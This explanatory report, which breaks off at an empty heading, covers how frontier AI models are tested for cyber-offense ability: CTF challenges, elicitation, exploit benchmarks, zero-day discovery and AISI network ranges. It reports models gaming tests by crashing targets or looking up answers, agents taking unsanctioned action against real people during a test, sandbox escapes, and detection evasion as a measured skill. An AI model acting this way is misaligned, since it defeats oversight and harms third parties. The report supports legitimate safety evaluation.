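# Evaluating the Cyber-Offense Capabilities of Frontier AI Models

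## What did the 2023 paper ask evaluators to measure, and how is a cyber test run?

A cyber-offense evaluation tests how well an AI model can attack computer systems by finding software flaws, writing code to exploit them, and moving through a network. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests before release, as do two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They want to know how much a model would help a criminal or a hostile state, and what it could do if it tried to cause harm without being asked.

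A faulty door lock can illustrate three terms from computer security. Suppose holding down two keys while turning the handle opens an office keypad lock without the code. This fault is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. The two-key trick is an exploit. In software, an exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to make a system do something it should not. While the lock's maker does not know about the fault, it is a zero-day, and no fix exists. Once the maker ships a repair, the fault is no longer a zero-day, but the trick still works on every lock whose owner has not installed the repair.

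### The 2023 framework

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general plan for testing models for dangerous abilities. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and nine other institutions, including the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the universities of Oxford, Cambridge, Toronto and Montreal. The paper counts a risk as extreme if the damage would be in the tens of thousands of lives or the hundreds of billions of dollars, or if it would disrupt the social and political order on a scale comparable to the outbreak of a war between states. A stolen customer database falls far short of that, but an attack that shut down a country's hospitals or power supply might qualify.

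They split the testing in two. A dangerous capability evaluation measures what a model can do if someone directs it to do harm, or if it is inclined to. An alignment evaluation measures whether it is so inclined, for example whether it pursues goals that no user gave it or resists being shut down. Cyber-offense stands at the head of their table of nine dangerous capabilities, and the entry breaks down into five skills that one could test:

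1. discovering vulnerabilities in hardware, software or data;
2. writing code that exploits them;
3. making good decisions after getting into a system or network;
4. evading detection and response, by people and by security software, while keeping to an objective;
5. inserting subtle bugs for later use, when working as a coding assistant.

Evaluators have tested the five skills unevenly. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are well suited to testing because a program can check whether an exploit worked. Testing decisions made inside a network requires a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines. Evasion is harder to test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which draws on discussions among the large AI developers, notes that ranges have no defenders for the model to evade. The Forum's list of skills under test leaves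 out planting bugs, although Shevlane and colleagues thought that even a coding assistant for a developer's own staff might need checking for that ability before use.

Under the 2023 paper's rule, a model counts as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The rule applies even if most users are honest or the model usually refuses. Those points matter afterwards, when the developer of a highly dangerous model has to show very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of good behaviour before deploying it. The rule leaves open how much skill is "sufficient". The table lists skills without levels, so developers have since had to write their own thresholds.

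Shevlane and colleagues also listed the qualities that a good set of tests should have. Several of them bear directly on cyber:

- Tests should span a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers can watch a model approach a danger level instead of finding out once it has passed. Easy tests wear out: by 2025 OpenAI had stopped reporting results on high-school hacking challenges, because they were too easy to give any signal.
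- Testers should bring latent capabilities to the surface, by better prompting or by further training. A model may hold an ability that a plain question does not reveal.
- They should study the model both alone and with additions such as external tools. A model that can only describe an attack and a model with a command line are different propositions.
- Some tests need people. In cyber the obvious case is a controlled trial, in which one group attempts security tasks with the model's help and another with, say, only a search engine. An automatic test of the model alone cannot measure that difference.
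- Running the test must not itself create unacceptable risk.

The 2023 paper did not propose a cyber test. The only earlier cyber testing it mentions is by OpenAI and outside experts, who tested GPT-4's capabilities in cybersecurity operations, and it gives no results from that work.

The 2023 paper lists six limitations of evaluation: risks that depend on the world outside the model, unforeseen routes to harm, properties that are hard to detect (including a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test), abilities that appear suddenly at larger scale, an immature community of outside testers, and too much trust in the results. It also lists four hazards of testing itself. Testing can spread dangerous know-how, increase competition between developers, reward models that only look safe, and cause harm while it is under way.

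### How a test runs

The parts of a cyber test are easiest to see in a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge. This is a self-contained security puzzle that the solver wins by breaking into a target and retrieving a hidden string, called the flag.

The tester first sets up the target, usually an isolated virtual machine running a flawed program, and puts the flag where only a successful attacker could read it. The model then receives a written objective, which makes the test simpler than a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise gives the model an explicit goal, while a real attacker works under ambiguity. Telling the model that there is a flag also reveals that there is a way into the target.

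A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software around it that lets it run commands and keep working. The scaffold shows the model the objective and the record so far. The model writes its reasoning and a command, the scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the record, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call this pattern ReAct, for reasoning and acting. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a typical setup, with a Linux machine that has common offensive security tools installed and a harness through which the model can call them or run commands much as a person would.

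Testers often limit this cycle with a token budget, which caps how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. Tokens are words or pieces of words. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's results for ten models on 71 CTF challenges, with five attempts at each challenge and 50 million tokens per attempt. The models learned whether they had succeeded but got no feedback on partial progress. All ten were still improving when the budget ran out, so even these scores are lower bounds on what the models can do.

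The importance of the token budget became clear only recently. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. Older models had tended to get stuck early, so a larger budget mostly just increased the cost. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated how long a task, measured by the time a human would need, a model can complete with 80% reliability. For one recent model, the estimate was around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and around 4 hours with 50 million.

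The tester must also decide how to handle safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get a deployed model to do. Because a refusal is weak evidence about ability, developers often test once before adding any safeguards to find the model's maximum capability, again afterwards to see how far the safeguards reduce it, and once more close to release. When CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3, they ran the American comparison models with system-level safeguards off, although the public versions have them on. A score with safeguards off approximates what an attacker who has found a way round them can get from the model, but overstates what an ordinary user can get. Testing this way can also be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* concerns agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test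 with open internet access and partly disabled filters.

A program checks the result at the end of the test. For a CTF challenge, it compares the string the model submits with the flag, which is quick and requires no judgment, but a model can still pass by cheating. Hamin and Edelman, of CAISI, searched the centre's own test records in 2025. On an internal benchmark of known vulnerabilities, they found that in at least 4.8% of the logs a model had passed by crashing the target server, with a flood of traffic or similar, instead of using the vulnerability in question. On a public set of CTF challenges, models had occasionally looked up the answers online. A score is therefore hard to trust until a person or another model has read the transcripts.

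### Elicitation

Prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget all affect how much of a model's ability a test brings out. Choosing them is called elicitation, and it can affect the results as much as the choice of model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

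In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) show how much a model's score can depend on the test setup. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF, a benchmark built from high-school-level challenges. With a basic scaffold, ten actions and a single attempt, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks. With more tools, a fuller record of its own work, 30 turns, a planning step and five attempts, the same model solved 79. None of the changes took elaborate engineering.

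A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, since another tester may get a higher score with a better setup. A high score is much stronger evidence that the model has the skill, provided it did not cheat or see the answers in training. Comparisons between developers are also less reliable, because each uses its own scaffold and tools, and no standard exists.

### Why repeated attempts matter

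Models do not behave identically each time, so testers run each task several times. The usual summary is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model succeeds on 30% of attempts (p = 0.3) and gets ten attempts (k = 10), the chance that it fails all ten is 0.7^10, or about 0.028, so pass@10 is about 97%. An attacker needs only one success, and usually knows immediately when an attempt has worked, so a 70% failure rate matters less to an attacker than it would to an employer. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so ten would cost about $100.

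The formula is easy to misuse, because p is the success rate on a single task and a benchmark score is an average over many. GPT-4o's first result above, 26 of 85, is a success rate of about 30%, for which the formula gives a 97% chance of success in ten attempts. With ten attempts per task on the same basic scaffold, GPT-4o solved 43 of 85, or about half. It could nearly always solve some tasks but hardly ever solve others, and ten attempts made little difference on the tasks it was very unlikely to solve.

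Nobody knows p exactly, either. Testers make n attempts, count c successes and estimate from those. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an unbiased estimate for each task:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. With three successes in ten attempts, pass@5 comes to 1 − 21/252, about 92%. Putting the measured 0.3 straight into the simpler formula gives 83%, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

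Outside the laboratory, the most doubtful assumption is that attempts are independent. An attacker with a copy of a program can attack it in private all day, and pass@k is about the right measure for that case. But tests seldom account for what can happen on a live network, where a failed attempt may set off an alarm and the defenders may then close the way in before the next one.

Many short attempts are not always the best use of a fixed budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts, each a tenth as long, though only on tasks outside cyber. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks and probably the most similar of these to hacking, the ten short attempts raised average success from 66% to 72%. Newer models gained less from the split, and one did worse.

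### The first follow-up

Mary Phuong, one of the 2023 paper's 21 authors, was also first author of its first direct follow-up, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), which applied the framework to Google's Gemini 1.0 models. *Gemini* (2023), Google's own report on the models, summarises the cyber tests. Testers gave the models a command line and a set of CTF challenges, and also asked them to identify security fixes and vulnerabilities in source code. The stronger models solved some entry-level challenges, but all of them struggled with tasks that required longer exploration and planning. Turtayev and colleagues report that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks on InterCode-CTF. Within the year, they reached 81 of 85 using OpenAI models, better elicitation and repeated attempts, so part of the gap probably reflects how the earlier team ran its test. They also suspected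 that the OpenAI models had seen some of the answers in training. By 2026, AISI was recording success rates near 100% for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the longest tasks in its own suite of narrow cyber challenges, which take a human up to 12 hours.

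## Can models find vulnerabilities and write working exploits?

AISI sorts its CTF challenges into four tiers by the experience a person would need to solve them: technical non-expert, apprentice (less than a year in the field), practitioner, and expert (usually ten years or more). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that the best models' success rate on apprentice tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It had five runs at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per run. AISI caps its two easiest tiers at 2.5 million tokens, so percentages from different tiers are not directly comparable.

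Public CTF sets have lost their usefulness faster. Cybench, a collection of 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions, is now saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. Mythos Preview solves nearly all the tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress.

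The answers to old challenges may also have been in the models' training data, as Turtayev and colleagues suspected. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, avoided this problem by entering OpenAI's GPT-5 in live competitions with newly written challenges. In the hardest of the three, GPT-5 came 25th of the 368 teams that solved anything, one place behind a team then ranked third in the world. It solved one cryptographic puzzle in 35 minutes. The median successful team submitted its answer almost six hours after the puzzle came out, though some of those teams were presumably working on other puzzles for part of that time. The researchers also helped GPT-5 a little by pasting in the challenges and showing it the error message when an answer failed.

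### The cyber time horizon

Tiers are coarse, so AISI also tracks the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, which it calls the cyber time horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. AISI measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, using timed expert attempts for over a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. Models attempt every task with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, which is low by current standards but keeps old and new models comparable. AISI then calculates the horizon from the success rates at different task lengths, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes.

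In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time of this horizon at 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The difference matters more than it may seem to. If a horizon starts at H and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H × 2^(t/d).

Starting from 16 minutes, doubling every 8 months for a year gives 16 × 2^(12/8), or about 45 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months gives about 94 minutes. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, and AISI does not offer its fitted curve as a forecast. The 4.7-month estimate is fairly robust. Leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and the evaluator METR's results on software engineering tasks imply a similar 4.2 months.

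Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both far above the trend, but the suite can't show how far, because only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the cap. Estimating where a model's reliability drops to 80% requires tasks that it fails, and there were hardly any left. Few of the six task lengths are based on timing people, either.

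### Known flaws in real software

CTF challenges are designed to have a solution, whereas ordinary software is much larger and isn't guaranteed to contain an exploitable flaw. Three benchmarks therefore use real flaws that the software's maintainers have since fixed. They differ in how far the model has to get toward a working exploit.

CyberGym is the least demanding of these benchmarks. It contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 large projects, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). The model reads a description of a flaw and must produce an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the same input does not crash the repaired version. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, scored 85.6% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability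 benchmark*. Scores probably can't rise much further. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and suspects that models lose more points by crashing the program through a different flaw. When any crash counts, frontier models succeed more than 95% of the time.

A crash proves that a flaw is real, but an attacker usually wants control. ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University, measures how close a model can get to that control. It uses 41 past flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark breaks exploitation into 16 ranked capabilities. The lowest is reaching the flawed code, and the highest is running code of the model's choosing in the whole V8 process, which in a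 browser is like taking over a tab. Software checks every capability and replays the more advanced exploits with the memory rearranged, so that an exploit that worked once by luck does not pass.

V8's standard protections stay on during the test, including a sandbox that isolates the memory a web page can access. Several models made progress inside the sandbox, but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. It reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model reached that level, on two flaws, using a proprietary scaffold.

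*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is larger and has no partial credit. It contains 898 past flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must then run code with privileges it should not have and use them to read a flag. A second AI agent reviews the record of the attempt to check that the exploit used the assigned flaw rather than an easier one nearby. When human experts audited 58 of these judgments, one judge model agreed with them on all 58 and another on 56.

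In the main experiment, each model had one two-hour attempt per flaw, with standard protections switched off. Wang and colleagues then turned the protections back on and reran the successes.

| Model | Ran code through the assigned flaw | Ran code by any route | Assigned-flaw successes that survived standard protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
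| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

The protections stopped most exploits, so the headline scores overstate what these models could do to an up-to-date machine. In other ways the scores are too low. Mythos Preview was still adding successes when its time ran out, and it added more when the limit rose to six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour. The newer Opus 4.7 scored worse than Opus 4.6, partly because it often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and gave up.

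That judgment must sometimes have been right. Wang and colleagues did not restrict the benchmark to flaws that someone had already exploited, and many of the 898 may offer no way to run code. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, or 17% of the total. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70% of the flaws are exploitable with protections off. If 65% are, about 584 tasks are solvable, and Mythos Preview solved 27% of them.

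Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (30.4%), GPT-5.6 Sol (30.3%), Claude Fable 5 (28.4%) and Claude Opus 5 (22.0%). If the 65% ceiling is about right, Astra solved roughly two-thirds of the solvable tasks. GPT-5.5-Cyber had already reached 39.5% in June, according to Neowin, so the jump is less abrupt than that list suggests. Some of the rise since the original experiment may also come from the setup, because OpenAI ran its own models in its own research environment and reports each model's best score at any effort setting.

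### Contamination, and tests that plant no flaw

Models may remember the answers to known flaws, as well as to old CTF challenges, because the fix and often a working exploit are public. Evaluators call this contamination. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it doubted the score for this reason. It built a replacement from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, and Astra scored 39.0% on it.

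Memory may not explain the whole drop. Lee and Brumley chose flaws that were known, or strongly suspected, to let an attacker run code. OpenAI describes its 20 flaws only as recent and high-severity, so some may be impossible to exploit fully. During the test, Astra also found two zero-days in V8 and used them in an exploit, which it could not have done from memory. OpenAI was reporting both zero-days to the maintainers.

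Anthropic had come to rely on zero-days some months earlier. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, explain that the model had mostly saturated their benchmarks, and that a flaw nobody knew about cannot have been in its training data. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. Another copy of the model then judged whether the reported flaw was real and important. They did a thousand runs on one operating system known for its security, which cost under $20,000 in total. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

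The team says it found thousands of serious flaws this way. Outsiders could check very few of them in April, because over 99% were still unpatched and therefore secret. The best evidence on their quality is a sample of 198 reports that hired security professionals reviewed by hand. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues do not give the number of flaws the model missed, which nobody could know, so a hunt for zero-days can show that a model finds some of them but cannot produce a success rate.

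FrontierCyber, a suite from the testing company Irregular, is an attempt to get a rate without planting anything. The model receives a current, off-the-shelf piece of software or hardware and an objective that the testers can verify, and has to find its own way in. That may take a new vulnerability or a known one that still works in the configuration at hand. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular groups the challenges by how hard it expects them to be:

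| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's worst results outside the Elite tier were on Easy challenges. People's expectations of difficulty are evidently a poor guide to how hard challenges are for these models, so I would not read much into the tier names.

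The zero-days Astra found in the suite included a flaw in a widely used database system that would let someone with network access run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which a real attacker would need a second flaw to escape. Astra also found a way for an app on an up-to-date mobile device to change or delete text messages when it only had permission to read them.

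Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, meaning systems with strong, current protections. But OpenAI reports that in its own expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox using flaws it had discovered itself, and combined several more to take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Those results were a major reason OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber risk rating. Both accounts can be true if the targets differed, or if the experts gave the model more help than Irregular's automated setup did. OpenAI has published too little about its assessments to tell whether either explanation is right.

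### Has finding improved as much as exploiting?

Most of the benchmarks above test exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had called the two models equal because they relied partly on scores from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly on benchmarks too saturated to separate the models.

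Anthropic's internal results also show that the big improvement was in exploitation. Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview write exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, the models looked for ways to crash roughly a thousand open-source projects, and the researchers graded each crash from 1 to 5 by severity. Opus 4.6 produced 150 to 175 crashes of grade 1 and about 100 of grade 2, while Mythos Preview produced 595 across the two grades. At grade 5, which means full control over what the program does next, Opus 4.6 had none and Mythos Preview had ten.

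A model that can write exploits is dangerous even if it can't find new vulnerabilities, because most attacks use flaws that already have a fix, and attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. The model also built 8 exploits for flaws in an operating system kernel, each in under six hours. Many organisations take much longer to test and install a patch.

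The case that vulnerability discovery has also jumped rests mainly on counts of newly recorded vulnerabilities. Epoch AI tracked 21 notable organisations and found that their high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May. The rise continued in June, when *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300, around 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos.

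These numbers are hard to interpret because spending on the search for vulnerabilities rose at the same time. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their own software with the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search. The security startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased, but recognising a flaw that another model has already located may be far easier than finding it in a large codebase.

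The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview examined their code. Of the five problems it reported, one was a real, low-severity vulnerability and four were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that AI was already very good at finding vulnerabilities before Mythos. I think that is plausible, but curl is a single project with unusually few flaws left to find. A fairer comparison would give an old and a new model the same code and the same budget.

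FrontierCyber comes closest to that. Astra and Sol faced the same challenges, and Irregular reports that Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol did not identify. At equal prices per token, Astra's successful runs were also much cheaper, so heavier spending probably doesn't explain the difference. This points to a real improvement in discovery between the two models, although the overall scores combine discovery with exploitation. Anthropic also reports better vulnerability discovery in its November release, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). When Epoch AI looked in June, it found no unsaturated benchmark for discovery in source code that could be used to check such a claim.

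## Can models carry out a whole intrusion on their own?

A working exploit usually gets an attacker onto one machine, which rarely holds the valuable data. An attack on a company goes through several stages. The attacker looks for machines to target and learns what runs on them (reconnaissance), gets into one (first access), turns an ordinary user's permissions into an administrator's (gaining privileges), and uses that machine to get into others (moving between machines). Only then can the attacker steal, change or destroy something (reaching the objective). Each stage can take many steps, and a late step may depend on a password found much earlier.

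CTF challenges test such skills one at a time, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can use them in sequence. Suppose an attack needs 32 steps in a row, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single failure ends the attack, the chance of finishing is 0.95^32, or about 19%. At 99% per step, it is about 72%. In practice, a model can often retry a failed step or find a way around it, so the result also depends on how well it recovers from mistakes and whether anyone notices them.

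UK AISI started with public CTF challenges but later built its own cyber ranges because the challenges were unrealistic, too simple, and represented defenders' monitoring poorly (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*).

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI arranged the vulnerabilities into a chain of 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the chain, though this figure is rough, since an earlier estimate was 14 hours. The second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. The model starts with network access on both ranges, so neither tests whether a model can break in.

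*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 did on the two ranges. With 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest of the seven, averaged 9.8. The best single run reached step 22, about two-thirds of the way through the steps. Because the later steps take longer, the researchers estimated that this run covered roughly 6 of the 14 hours they then thought an expert would need for the whole attack. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and no run got past three.

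The study also found that the number of steps completed rises with the logarithm of the token budget. If T is the budget, then roughly

steps = a + b × log₁₀(T),

where b is the number of steps gained each time the budget grows tenfold. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and, in AISI's later report on Mythos Preview, 16 steps with 100 million. That makes b about 6, so doubling the budget adds a little under two steps. The researchers saw no plateau up to 100 million tokens. An attacker needs no particular skill to buy this improvement, though each further doubling costs twice as much as the last one. A run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

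A newer model can improve results as much as a larger token budget. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6 came out, averaged 22 steps with the same 100 million tokens. Its improvement over Opus 4.6 was about as large as the one Opus 4.6 got from ten times as many tokens. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 runs. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, so the other seven must have averaged about 18.

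AISI then tested a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved further along in the model's development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With only ten runs each, chance could easily produce that gap. But the later checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 runs. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of that range, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

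Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the frontier. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A full run with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $1.19 per run but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and developers can't withdraw the models once they are released.

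Both ranges are easier than most real targets. They have no defenders and few defensive tools, and a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

### Zero Energy

AISI wanted its next hard range, Zero Energy, to last. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range with help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Zorz (2026) lists some of its protections in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for privileged work, the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and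 the range runs endpoint protection, software that automatically blocks suspicious activity on a machine.

The biggest change from The Last Ones is that AISI planted no route for the models to find. It told them to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section and gave no advice on how.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs and the median times and costs:

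| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the test cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, but its true success rate could still be well below 100%. A model with a true rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of twelve straight successes, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is probably higher than that. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence than the successes, as low scores generally are. AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

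Headlines mostly used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some also compared that time with the five months AISI had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI spent those months building the network. A useful comparison would be with human attackers on the same range. AISI also can't precisely quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

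AISI was also struck by how the models worked. They formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking and ran experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, perhaps partly because a model could follow a planted route through them with little original research. Even so, the result shows that the two Astra models can do such research when they have to, for many hours without help.

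### What the limits of the test undermine

AISI lists many limits to the result, and they weaken different conclusions.

**The safeguards were off during the test**, so the result doesn't show that someone using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra could attack a company with it. It is still good evidence of what the model can do. If downloadable models stay four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber, as AISI estimated in the summer, the safeguards will protect against this level of ability for only a limited time. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

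**The models started further inside than AISI intended.** A network configuration error let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but AISI treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", where an attacker already has a foothold. Zero Energy, like the earlier ranges, therefore provides little evidence about first access, but it does test what comes afterwards. Many real attackers also begin with a foothold, because an employee has opened a malicious attachment or reused a stolen password. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

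Endpoint protection ran automatically on the range, but no person or AI system investigated alerts, cut off machines or changed passwords. The results therefore can't show whether the models would escape detection or keep their access on a live network. This is probably the most serious limitation. GPT-6.2 Astra worked for a median of more than 15 hours, and its experiments may well have produced alerts that a competent security team would have had time to act on. The limitation matters less when assessing the risk to organisations that have no such team, or none at night.

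Zorz reports several smaller limits. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards login secrets, because they did not work well on the range's virtual machines. The software updates dated from before September 2026. A model only had to recover the credential of the research section's main administrator account and did not have to steal or damage anything. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. That probably made it easier to navigate, but it also removed some of the weaknesses that attackers usually rely on.

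Other parts of the setup limited performance. The models had no internet access, and AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could each improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". That is true of this network, but better results on a range without monitoring would not necessarily carry over to a monitored one.

The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Irregular's more modest assessment of hardened targets. A company network gives an attacker many services to combine, while a single hardened product may offer only a few ways in, and Zero Energy had some of its protections switched off. These reports don't share a definition of "hardened", so readers can't tell from the word alone which result is more impressive.

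### Evasion

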